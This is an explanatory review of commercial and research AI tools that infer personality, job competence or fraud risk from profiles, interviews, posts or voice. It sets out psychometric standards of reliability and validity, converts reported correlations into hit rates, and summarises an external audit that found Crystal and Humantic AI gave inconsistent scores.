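# AI tools that infer character or risk from personal data: what they claim and what the evidence shows

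## What these tools claim, and what would show that a score is valid

Some companies sell software that infers a person's character, competence or likelihood of doing harm from personal data, such as an online profile, a photograph, a recorded interview or a few seconds of speech. Employers, insurers, sales teams and government agencies use the resulting score or label to decide whom to interview, which claim to investigate or how to address a client. Employers have given applicants personality tests since the early 1900s, but most of the newer tools don't use a questionnaire. The person being scored is usually not the customer and may never learn that a score exists.

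Crystal, for example, sells personality profiles of people who have never taken its test. According to Crystal's *Our Technology*, the software predicts a personality type from job titles, skills, interests and similar entries on professional networks. A salesperson typically opens a LinkedIn profile, clicks a button, reads the predicted type in a side panel and adapts the pitch, according to ZoomInfo's *Crystal Knows Review 2026*. Crystal also sells to employers, and when Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) examined the product in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, it offered a "job fit" score that compared applicants with an ideal profile.

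HireVue scores recorded video interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on camera with no interviewer present. Employers use the scores to choose who goes on to the next round. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* lists 19 competencies that the company can score this way, including adaptability and problem solving.

The third example, Clearspeed, needs even less from the person being scored. It asks a policyholder a short set of yes-or-no questions, analyses the sound of the answers and reports "minimal" or "elevated" risk. It sells this to insurers for use when people apply, claim or renew. The Fox Business article *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* lists the insurer Allianz and the US Department of Defense among Clearspeed's customers. Deutsche Bank's description of the company says the product is not a lie detector and that its purpose is to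 assess the risk of fraud.

Sellers of tools that infer personality type, competence or fraud risk all claim that something the software can measure correlates, closely enough to act on, with something the buyer cannot see. In *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues read the websites of 229 hiring services that offer to infer applicants' emotions and related states. They found that the services promised employers more accurate hiring, better fit and protection against inauthentic candidates.

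### From data to decision

Nearly all these tools work in the same way. The vendor (the company that builds and sells the tool) collects data about a person and turns them into features, which are quantities a computer can process. A statistical model combines the features into a score, using weights learned from earlier cases in which the answer, called the ground truth, was already known. A person then reads the score and decides what to do.

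According to HireVue's documentation, its software transcribes the applicant's speech, and a language model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A regression model then maps the numbers onto a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". The system does not use facial expressions or tone of voice. *How to Assess Personality Using AI*, from INSEAD Knowledge, describes an older and simpler method. Software counts words in categories such as negative emotion or references to other people, then converts the counts into trait scores using correlations that psychologists have found between word use and questionnaire results. This method needs a few thousand words from each person.

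Crystal's features are even cruder. In its published list, the job title "nurse" adds 8.33 points to the trait it calls Steadiness, and "president" adds 13.14 points to Dominance. Every nurse gets the same 8.33 points, so any difference between two nurses' scores has to come from the rest of their profiles. Much of the score therefore describes the groups a person belongs to.

Vendors say that a human makes the final decision. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* says that "scores are inputs" and that the employer sets the thresholds. How much human judgment this involves depends on how the employer uses the scores. Rhea and colleagues describe a hypothetical personnel department that ranks applicants by one predicted trait and discards all but the top 25 before anyone reads a résumé. A person chose that rule, but applicants below the cutoff are rejected on their score alone. The way scores are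 displayed can also affect the decision. HireVue recommends that employers hide the numeric score and show tiers such as top, middle and bottom, which makes two applicants just either side of a boundary look more different than they are.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Suppose a developer has a thousand recorded interviews and wants to train a model to score conscientiousness. The known answers used for training can come from a questionnaire the applicants fill in, from observers who watch the recordings, or from later outcomes such as performance reviews. The resulting scores would measure different things in each case, even if the recordings and the algorithm were identical.

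*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) borrows the terms "identity" for what self-reports capture and "reputation" for what observers' ratings capture. Neither is the trait itself, because people flatter themselves on questionnaires, especially when a job is at stake, and observers have no access to thoughts and feelings. Self-reports may therefore be better for measuring a mostly inward trait like emotional stability, and observers' ratings for a visible one like extraversion. Reputation is easier than identity to predict from a recording, because the recording contains roughly the same information the observers had.

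HireVue's interview scores are based on observers' ratings. About 60 trained raters scored answers, with two or three raters for each answer, and the company writes that its models "mimic trained expert human rater judgements". It reports an average correlation of 0.69 between software and raters over 99,411 responses. (A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship, with 0 meaning no such relationship.) That is good evidence that the software can stand in for the raters, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right about who would do the job well. For its game-based tests, HireVue instead used conventional cognitive test results as the ground truth. Hundreds of people played the games and took the conventional tests, and the model learned to predict the test results.

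Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it doesn't remove errors the raters share. *AVI-Personality* (2026), a research dataset of video interviews, uses averaged observer ratings as its ground truth for training and evaluating models. If all the raters mark down a foreign accent or mistake fluency for competence, the error remains in the average and the model learns it. HireVue tries to counter part of this problem by penalising score gaps between demographic groups during training. This can reduce those gaps, but it doesn't correct mistakes that affect all groups equally.

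Outcomes look like the most objective ground truth, and they are usually the most relevant to a buyer, but they depend on somebody recording them. A fraud model learns from the frauds an insurer caught, and insurers catch fraud where they look for it. In the voice example, Clearspeed's *Frequently asked questions* says the company encoded "the visual and audio intelligence from our human experts" in its AI. This suggests that the AI was built to reproduce expert judgement, and that confirmed fraud was used only in a later check, if at all.

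### The Big Five and DISC

Two schemes supply most of the traits in what follows. The Big Five is the standard model in academic psychology. It describes personality by a person's position on five scales:

- openness (curiosity, taste for new ideas and experiences)
- conscientiousness (order, diligence, self-control)
- extraversion (sociability, energy, assertiveness)
- agreeableness (trust, warmth, readiness to cooperate)
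- neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood), which vendors tend to reverse and sell as "emotional stability"

Hickman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that conscientiousness predicts performance in a wide range of jobs, but how well it does so is disputed. Rhea and colleagues quote industrial psychologists who call the validity of personality measures for job performance "often disappointingly low".

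DISC, sometimes written DiSC, sorts people by four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Its "conscientiousness" differs from the Big Five trait of the same name, and one vendor that reports both schemes has relabelled the DISC version "calculativeness", perhaps to avoid confusion. Crystal calls DISC scientifically validated, but Rhea and colleagues found little scholarly work on its reliability or validity for hiring, and DiSC's own website describes the scores as "not recommended for pre-employment screening". In the version of Crystal that Rhea's team examined, the four scores added up to 100%, so a higher score on one trait meant a lower score on at least one other. Scores like these describe the balance of traits within one person and do not directly show whether one applicant is steadier than another, which is what an employer would want to know.

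### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. A test is reliable over time if, for example, an applicant's teamwork score barely changes when they record a second interview two weeks later. The score should also stay about the same if the applicant saves their résumé in another file format or answers a second set of questions meant to be equivalent.

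Vendors often advertise consistency, which is a weaker claim than validity. HireVue describes its models as "completely consistent" because every applicant faces the same questions and the same algorithm. This is a real advantage over human panels, where an applicant's score can depend on whether the interviewer is strict or lenient. But a program that always gives the same transcript the same score can still score the same person differently next month if they are tired, have practised more or tell a different story. Interview scores are known to be unstable over time. Hickman and colleagues cite research on 2,060 people in which interview scores a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35, whereas personality questionnaire scores six years apart correlated at 0.63 to 0.83.

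The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work published jointly by three US professional associations, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (Shepard, 2016, *Validity Reprise and Progress*). A test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. A DISC type may be a harmless way to start a conversation with a client but an indefensible way to reject an applicant, and evidence for the first use does not support the second.

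Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence, which *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) defines compactly in the course of testing chatbots:

- Convergent validity is agreement with an established measure of the same trait. People whom the software scores as extraverted also come out as extraverted on a good questionnaire.
- Discriminant validity is independence from measures of different traits. The extraversion score does not follow agreeableness just as closely, which would suggest that the software has picked up general likeability.
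- Criterion validity is the power to predict an outcome that matters. Applicants with high conscientiousness scores get better performance reviews a year after hiring.

Discriminant validity is the easiest kind of validity to neglect. Developers tune a model to agree with its ground truth as closely as possible, but this doesn't stop the scores for five traits from all reflecting one overall impression.

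The three products described at the beginning need different evidence. A profile inferred from LinkedIn should at least agree with a proper test taken by the same people, and an employer would also need evidence that it predicts job outcomes. An interview score should both agree with raters and predict job outcomes. The decisive test of a voice score is whether "elevated" callers turn out to have committed fraud more often than "minimal" callers when investigators do not know which group a claim came from. If they know, they will investigate the flagged claims more thoroughly and find more fraud, even if the flags are random.

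Outsiders can seldom run such checks. NCME, one of the three associations that developed the *Standards*, lists the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them as one of the issues in the 2014 revision.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it is worthless as a test of honesty. A valid test, however, must be reliable. If a score varies a lot while the trait stays the same, most of that variation has nothing to do with the trait, so the score cannot track the trait closely, whatever the theory behind it.

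### How noise limits a correlation

This last point has an exact form. Classical test theory treats each measurement as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores. Random error widens the spread of both measures and adds nothing to what they share. The correlation therefore shrinks by the square root of each reliability:

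observed r = true r × √(reliability of the tool × reliability of the ground truth)

If a tool with a reliability of 0.80 is checked against observers' ratings with a reliability of 0.31, the expected correlation is at most about 0.50 (√(0.80 × 0.31)), even if the tool and the raters measure exactly the same trait (a true r of 1). With a true r of 0.6, it is about 0.30. Ratings this noisy do occur. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which applies the same formula to questionnaires for language models, reports human ratings with reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62.

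A tool may be better than its weak correlation with a poor ground truth suggests, so its defenders can fairly use the formula to correct for noise in the ground truth. Correcting for noise in the tool is not justified, because the employer or insurer acts on the noisy score, and that is the score to evaluate. The formula also assumes that errors in the tool and the ground truth are independent. When software and raters are both influenced by the same accent in the same recording, they share an error, and the observed correlation can be too high.

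### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation (r) between score and trait is easier to picture as a hit rate: the share of people scored above the median who are truly above the median on the trait. If score and trait both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

The formula comes from geometry. The trait equals r times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. If the score and the remainder are plotted against each other in standard units, people scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. Those above the median on both score and trait fill a wedge with an angle of 90° plus arcsin(r). Dividing that angle by 360° gives their share of everybody. Doubling that share gives the proportion of people with above-median scores who are also above the median on the trait.

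| Correlation of score and trait | Scored above the median, and truly above it | Scored above the median, but truly below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.69 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The row for 0.69 corresponds to HireVue's agreement with its raters. Of the answers that the software puts in the upper half, the raters would have put roughly a quarter in the lower half. Extreme scores are more informative than scores near the average. At r = 0.3, someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean has about a 74% chance of truly being above the median.

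The table also helps in interpreting advertised percentages. Crystal claims "~85%" accuracy, based on self-reports and peer reports. If that meant 85% of people were placed on the correct side of the median, the correlation would have to be about 0.89, higher than the correlation between people's scores on those personality questionnaires and their scores six years later. Crystal presumably means something else, but a buyer can do little with the number without knowing what counts as a correct result and how often guessing would produce one.

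A weak correlation can still be worth money. If 10,000 people apply for 5,000 places, a lottery would pick about 2,500 who are truly above the median, and a tool with r = 0.2 would pick about 2,820. For a large employer, those 320 additional above-median hires may repay a cheap test many times over, particularly if the realistic alternative is a hurried human reading of résumés. The same applies to an insurer with a million claims, or to a sales team with a long list of prospects, where a wrong guess leads only to a clumsy email.

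Large samples can also mislead, because with enough data almost any correlation becomes statistically significant. INSEAD Knowledge, which is otherwise favourable to these tools, warns that such a correlation may be too small to matter. Among 10,000 people, an r of 0.03 comfortably passes the usual significance test but raises the hit rate only from 50% to 51%.

The tool with r = 0.2 turns away about 2,180 applicants who are truly above the median. That is fewer than a lottery would reject, but these applicants don't share in the employer's average gain. If the software consistently scores an applicant wrongly, that applicant will face the same error at every employer that uses it. Test theory has long set a stricter standard for decisions about individuals. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook that accepts a reliability of 0.80 for comparing groups, but treats 0.90 as the "bare minimum"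 for individual decisions and 0.95 as desirable.

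## Personality inferred from posts, likes and online profiles

Much of the early evidence that software can infer personality from online behaviour came from one Facebook application, myPersonality. It let people take psychological tests, see their results and donate their Facebook data to research. This gave researchers both a record of behaviour and questionnaire scores for the same people.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers to find out how much Facebook Likes give away. A Like is a click that endorses a page, such as a band, a brand or a joke, and the volunteers had an average of 170 each. The researchers turned Likes into trait scores in four steps:

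1. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 if not.
2. They compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a technique that finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together. Each user now had 100 numbers, called components, in place of 55,814 zeros and ones.
3. They fitted a linear regression: trait = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The C's are a user's components, and the computer chooses α and the weights β to bring the predictions as close as possible to the questionnaire scores.
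4. They tested the weights on people the model had not seen, by splitting the users into ten groups, fitting on nine, predicting the tenth and rotating.

The model's weights reflect correlations between Likes and scores, whatever the reason for them. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fans of Hello Kitty tended to be open but not very conscientious. Such associations may not last as fashions change, so a model of this kind needs regular retraining.

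The review *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and self-reported Big Five scores, with the highest for openness. Kosinski and colleagues noted that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the openness questionnaire, and concluded that Likes are roughly as informative as the test. That slightly overstates how informative Likes are, because both sittings contain random error. If the test's reliability is 0.50, one sitting correlates with the true trait at √0.50, or about 0.71, and the Likes correlate with it at 0.43/0.71, or about 0.61. For the other traits, the correlations between predicted and self-reported scores were only about half the questionnaire's reliability.

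The study also reported that the model could distinguish gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". This is the chance that the model correctly identifies the gay man when shown one gay and one straight man. The share of men labelled gay who are gay is a different figure, which also depends on how many men in the group are gay.

Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer's personality predictions with ratings by people who knew the volunteers. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), 86,220 people completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from their Likes correlated with their answers at 0.56, and ratings by their Facebook friends at 0.49. Only spouses were nearly as accurate as the computer, according to Stanford University (2015). Converted to hit rates, the correlations are about 69% for the computer and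 66% for friends.

The computer's scores also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and some outcomes better than people's ratings of themselves. For politics, at least, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Likes reveal political views directly (the 2013 model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases). A "personality" score computed from Likes can therefore include political information that has little to do with personality.

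Later work has generally found correlations lower than the 0.56. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, pooled the available studies and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis restricted to Facebook, found an average of 0.34. *Digital data and personality* (2024) covered 42 studies and found 0.30. The first two also found that accuracy improves when the model includes people's demographic details, so such a model may partly be measuring age and sex.

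The data used in the Likes studies are no longer freely available. In 2013 Likes were public by default, and volunteers could share their records through an app. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) describes Facebook's data interface as "at this time still open" to the project when it collected posts in spring 2018. Facebook restricted outside apps' access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. Some researchers have continued to reuse the old myPersonality records. Vendors have moved to LinkedIn profiles and written text, and a high correlation obtained from hundreds of Likes is little evidence of how well either source predicts personality.

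### Scoring text with a general language model

A trained model can handle text much as it handles Likes. Software turns the text into numbers, as HireVue's does with interview answers, and a regression relates those numbers to questionnaire scores. A general language model such as ChatGPT needs no such training, so the user can just paste in the text and ask for a score. Researchers call this zero-shot inference. It has made personality scoring cheap, because nobody has to collect thousands of questionnaires first.

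The first well-known test was by Peters and Matz, in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). They took the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 adult myPersonality users, about 3,400 words per person. They gave the updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, with the instruction to "rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" from 1 to 5 and return only the numbers. They ran each request three times and averaged the results into one score per trait.

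The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for an earlier model trained specifically on Facebook text. The language models reached most of their accuracy with far fewer than 200 updates. How they arrive at their scores is unknown, as Peters and Matz acknowledge. Presumably their training text contains many descriptions of people alongside things those people said and did.

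A correlation shows only whether the model ranks people in roughly the right order, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are too high or too low. Women in this sample did not rate themselves as significantly more conscientious than men rated themselves, yet both models gave women higher conscientiousness scores. The correlations were about as strong among women as among men, but an employer who used the scores to rank both sexes together would still favour women because of a difference that was not significant in the questionnaires.

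Marengo and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians, mostly young women, and repeated each request ten times. Their results show how much the consistency of a score depends on what changes between one scoring and the next:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation or reliability |
|---|---|
| Average of ten runs, same model, same posts | 0.95 or higher |
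| One model's scores with the other's, both years averaged | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Scores from one year's posts with scores from the next year's, models averaged | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Scores with self-reports, models and years averaged | 0.18 to 0.31 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row, but roughly half of the variation in the scores came from what people happened to post that year. The two models' scores also matched each other far more closely than they matched people's own answers, which suggests that the models interpret posts in similar ways and make similar mistakes. The last row already includes a correction for noise in the questionnaire, which had only two items per trait. Reversing that correction with the reported reliabilities gives about 0.13 to 0.23.

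Prompting alone has given mixed results with spoken language. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports some of the weakest, based on transcripts of research interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. Of 555 people interviewed, 518 had usable questionnaire scores. The highest correlation for any single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and the highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Some correlations were negative. Most trait correlations fell below 0.06 when only the first 100 words of a transcript were used. Results were better with a thousand words, but using the full transcript did not improve them further.

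The models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers made the test harder by stripping punctuation and common words from the transcripts. Standard lists of common words include "I" and "not", so removing them can lose clues and even reverse a sentence's meaning. But Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-5 mini in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* and found no correlation above 0.27 either. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (October 2026) tried GPT-5 mini again in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, this time leaving the transcripts in conversational form, and prompting still gave weak and inconsistent results.

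The 2026 study also trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. In the better of two runs, the correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. If those figures hold up, they are far better than anything from Likes. However, the interviews came from five earlier projects, with firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, injured people, students and other adults, and the questions differed between projects. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can score well by recognising which interviewees are firefighters. Testing the model within each group, or on a group left out of its training, would show whether this explains the results.

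*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, 2025) reports that trained models beat prompting by 45% on average. This result is open to doubt because the study treated each of its 935,102 Reddit posts as an independent case, although they came from at most 1,568 people. Posts by one person could therefore appear in both the training and the test data, and a model that recognised a writer's habits would already have seen that writer's scores.

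Tests of newer models are scarce. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot, asked users of GPT-5.2 Thinking to rate what the model inferred about them from their chats. Users gave about 73% of the personality inferences high ratings for accuracy, and the model never declined to offer one. But people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves, so these ratings are poor evidence that the inferences are valid. A stronger model may well extract more from a long conversation, but with a short text it is still limited to the information the text contains.

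### Two studies of LinkedIn profiles

LinkedIn matters more to employers than Facebook does, and vendors already promote language models for reading its profiles. Härtel's *In the Blink of an AI* (2026) tested this use by asking Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to score the owners of 406 LinkedIn profiles on the Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. Copilot scored every profile twice, and Härtel compared the scores with the results of tests the owners had taken.

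Copilot's two scorings of the same profile correlated at up to 0.81 for easily visible traits, but at as little as 0.31 for less visible ones. Its agreement with the tests was highest for intelligence, at 0.24, followed by openness and extraversion, at 0.20 each. For less visible traits, it did no better than chance in matching the tests.

Copilot's scores had other faults that would matter to an employer even if these correlations were higher. They were too favourable and bunched within a narrow range, so small and partly random differences would decide who ranked above whom. Scores for different traits were hard to tell apart, a failure of discriminant validity. Copilot also gave too much weight to single cues, and its scores had adverse effects on some demographic groups. Härtel concludes that claims of valid inference from LinkedIn are "not just overoptimistic, but potentially harmful".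 Härtel was not hostile to the idea, having worked two years earlier as a people analytics specialist at the chemicals company BASF and published a much more encouraging result.

The earlier study, *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen* (Härtel, Schuler and Back, 2024), also used 406 LinkedIn users. Three trained coders recorded 64 cues from each profile, such as the number of skills listed or whether the person was smiling. The researchers fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful cues towards zero, and tested it on people left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated with narcissism at 0.35 and with intelligence at 0.41. Users who scored higher on narcissism tended to have a background picture, list public speaking as a skill and smile less. Those who scored higher on intelligence tended to list honours and awards, describe their education and jobs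 in detail, and name schools with many followers.

Dolan (2024) says in *AI is surprisingly good at predicting narcissism based on LinkedIn profiles* that these correlations mean correctly identifying above-average people 67.5% and 70.5% of the time. Each percentage is 50% plus half the correlation. For traits that follow a bell curve, the formula in the previous section gives about 61% and 63%.

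Both studies use the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which holds that a judgment can be accurate only if the material contains valid cues and the judge uses them consistently and gives them the right weight. The 0.41 for intelligence shows that LinkedIn profiles contain valid cues, so a lack of information can't fully explain Copilot's 0.24.

Part of the gap probably comes from noise. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging ten runs would raise a reliability of 0.31 to about 0.82 and multiply any real correlation by about 1.6. An employer who asks Copilot only once doesn't get this benefit. Averaging also wouldn't help with a trait that has no real correlation, or with errors that recur in every run.

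Training probably explains more of the difference. The elastic net learned from real test scores how much weight to give each cue, while Copilot had only general associations. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found the same pattern in written answers to personality questions. Agreement with self-reports rose as researchers adapted the model to the task, and zero-shot models did worst. The elastic net also relied on people to look at every photograph and judge every description, and a product that needs three trained coders per applicant would lose much of its commercial appeal.

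So a vendor can't use the 2024 result to support a product that sends profiles to a general chatbot. It could train a model and try to automate the coding, but would then have to test that system on new people. The 2024 participants were German-speaking volunteers with nothing at stake, whereas applicants would remove a background picture once they learned that it counted against them.

### Are the tools as good as friends and family?

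The best recent evidence for language models comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models transcripts of people speaking freely about whatever was on their minds or in short daily video diaries. The models' Big Five scores agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Averaging the scores from all the models worked best, as expected if the models make somewhat different errors.

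The study is small, with just over 160 people, and it compares AI with friends and family only indirectly. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* says that AI may understand a person "better than your close family and friends", but adds further down that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The benchmark came from other research on other people. Of the comparisons below, only the first tested computer and human judges on the same volunteers.

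| Material and trait | Software's agreement with self-reports | People's agreement with self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes, Big Five (Youyou and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.49, Facebook friends |
| Many kinds of digital data, Big Five (*Digital data and personality*) | 0.30 | 0.38 to 0.57, human judges in 30 samples |
| Brief spoken diaries, mental health problems | 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.45, people who know the person |
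| LinkedIn profiles, extraversion | 0.20, Copilot | about 0.31, readers of the profile |

The third row comes from *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, which used the same approach to assess symptoms instead of personality. The human figure in the last row is converted from a result in *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles*. People who read two profiles and judged which person was more extraverted were 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong. That is a success rate of 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

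The table does not support a general claim that computers judge personality better than people do. Software did best when it had hundreds of Likes and a model trained on data from tens of thousands of people, or when people spoke candidly to researchers. In the pooled literature it is less accurate than human judges, though the two sets of studies differ too much for a strict comparison. A chatbot appears to judge personality from a LinkedIn profile less accurately than a stranger does.

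Some of the evidence does favor the tools. In most of these studies, the scores are more accurate than chance by a margin too large to be luck. Under good conditions, they are nearly as accurate as the judgment of someone who knows the person, at almost no cost. Pooling results across runs and models, and using longer stretches of text, improves accuracy further. For an employer, the relevant comparison is with a recruiter glancing at a profile rather than with a spouse. Härtel, referring to the 2024 model with its hand-coded cues, told Dolan that trained models can be more accurate than recruiters.

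This is enough for uses in which errors average out or do little harm. A psychologist can use inferred scores to study how traits relate to behaviour across thousands of people if the bias between groups is known. Otherwise, the psychologist would report the gap between GPT-4's conscientiousness scores for men and women as a real difference. An advertiser who chooses correctly between two messages 60% of the time still benefits, although people may object to being profiled for it. Someone curious about their own personality can have a diary scored and disagree with the result.

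A score needs much more predictive power to be useful for choosing between job applicants. Suppose an inferred trait correlates with the real one at 0.20, as Copilot's extraversion scores did, and the real trait correlates with job performance at 0.25. If the score is related to performance only through the trait, its correlation with performance is the product of the two, 0.05. About 51.6% of the applicants scored above the median would then be above-median performers, compared with 50% if applicants were chosen by coin toss. A profile might predict performance in other ways, such as through the experience it lists, but an employer can read that without a personality score.

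## Whether commercial products give the same person the same score

An outsider can check whether a product gives the same person the same personality score with just a subscription and some résumés. They submit the same person twice, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the file format, and compare the scores. The vendor doesn't have to give access to its model or agree to the test. Checking whether the score is valid requires the vendor's validation data or a large group of people who have taken a good test. Inconsistent scores are enough to rule out validity, though consistent scores do little to prove it.

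### The audit of Crystal and Humantic AI

Rhea and colleagues ran such a test between November 2020 and September 2021. They examined Crystal and a competitor, Humantic AI, which predicted both DISC and Big Five scores from résumés, LinkedIn profiles or Twitter accounts. The subscriptions cost about $3,000. The team recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 92 supplied a LinkedIn address and 89 a résumé. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined to stay independent, and could not rule out that the company changed its software afterwards.

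For each test, the team scored the students twice with one thing changed and calculated a rank correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings match. They required at least 0.90 and treated 0.95 as desirable, the textbook standards for decisions about individuals. They also checked whether scores had risen or fallen overall, which a rank correlation does not measure.

The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits each product scores.

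| What changed between the two scorings | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same file, back to back) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 31 days passed (same file) | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | no test | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| 7 to 10 months passed (LinkedIn profile) | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |

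Both products gave consistent scores when the team submitted the same file twice in a row. Crystal's scores were still identical a month later. Humantic AI's scores a month apart had correlations above 0.95, although its openness scores had shifted as a group. Humantic AI's scores were also largely consistent when the file format changed.

The clearest failure is the mismatch between Crystal's scores for students' résumés and for their LinkedIn profiles. The team scored both on the same day, within two weeks of receiving the résumé, so neither the student nor the software had much time to change. The correlation between the two Dominance scores was 0.23. Of the students whose résumés put them in the upper half for Dominance, only about 58% would also be in the upper half based on their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 50% by chance.

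Because a résumé and a LinkedIn profile contain different information, different scores would be defensible if Crystal had kept the two kinds apart. But it let employers rank applicants together whichever source their scores came from. The low correlation also limits how accurate the scores can be. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the correlation between them is the product of each score's correlation with the true trait. Since that product is 0.23, at least one score must correlate with the trait at 0.48 (√0.23) or less, which means a hit rate of 66% at best. If the errors overlap, as they may when both documents list the same job titles, the limit is lower still.

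Humantic AI did worse, and the team found part of the reason. When a résumé contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, the software drew on the LinkedIn profile and stored the link between the two. When the researchers then submitted a page that was blank except for the email address, the software returned the same personality as before. In one case it tied a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The link also worked in reverse, as the score for a LinkedIn profile changed after the researchers submitted a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". The researchers also tried Humantic AI's opt-out form, but the software kept producing profiles of people who had supposedly opted out.

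To keep these links from distorting the results, the team removed names, email addresses and web links from the résumés. It then scored the résumés with and without a LinkedIn link. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.08 for extraversion and at no more than 0.69 for any trait. With the link, the median extraversion score rose from 4.14 to 6.38, so applicants who included it would tend to look more outgoing.

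The article's list of dates puts two to three weeks between the two runs, although its text gives the gap as about four months and cites timing as a possible contributor to the drop. The run with links took place in early April 2021, between two runs of the plain résumés in late March and late April. Those two plain runs agreed with each other at 0.96 or better, so a change in the software could hardly explain the drop unless somebody reversed it within weeks.

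Timing is a bigger problem for Crystal's file-format result, because the product may have been updated between the two tests. Two students scored about 30 for Steadiness when the team submitted their résumés as plain text and about 60 when it submitted PDFs, while two others' scores moved the opposite way. No student scored between 40 and 50, so Crystal apparently sorted people into clusters, and a small change in the input could move someone from one cluster to another. But the team finished scoring the PDFs by mid-January and didn't start on the plain text until the end of March. The researchers discount the delay because Crystal's scores stayed the same throughout April, but that doesn't rule out an update in February or March. Neither an update nor a change of file format would justify giving the same applicant a different score.

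The LinkedIn scores also changed over seven to ten months. Humantic AI's Dominance scores correlated at only 0.22 over that period, far below the correlation for personality questionnaires taken six years apart. Some students had probably added a job or a degree, which gave the software new material, but character rarely changes much in under a year.

The participants' similarity probably lowered the correlations, because a tool that reads job titles will separate nurses from company presidents more consistently than it separates one computer science student from another. The team chose a narrow group deliberately, since applicants for the same job also tend to resemble each other. The audit did not cover the "job fit" scores, the written profiles that many customers read, or whether high scorers did well after being hired. Both vendors may have changed their products in the five years since.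 For the versions the team tested, the correlations are low enough to support the team's conclusion that employers could not treat either product as a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions.

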